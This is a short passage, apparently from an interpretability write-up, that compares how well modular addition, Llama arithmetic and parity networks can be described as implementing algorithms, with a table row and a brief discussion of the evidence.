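| Short description | Yes; five cosine terms | Partial; 28 neurons do much of the work in one layer, but no complete account exists | Yes for the method; unknown for the trained networks |

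The evidence for an algorithm is strongest in the modular addition network, mainly because its short formula also works when it replaces the network's logits. Llama meets the criteria for intermediate values and reuse, but so would a sufficiently complete set of digit rules.

For parity, we need to judge the method separately from the network that learns it. Counting the ones is an algorithm, but the trained networks seem to implement it imperfectly, and they may be no more reliable than a heuristic for counts that were rare in training.
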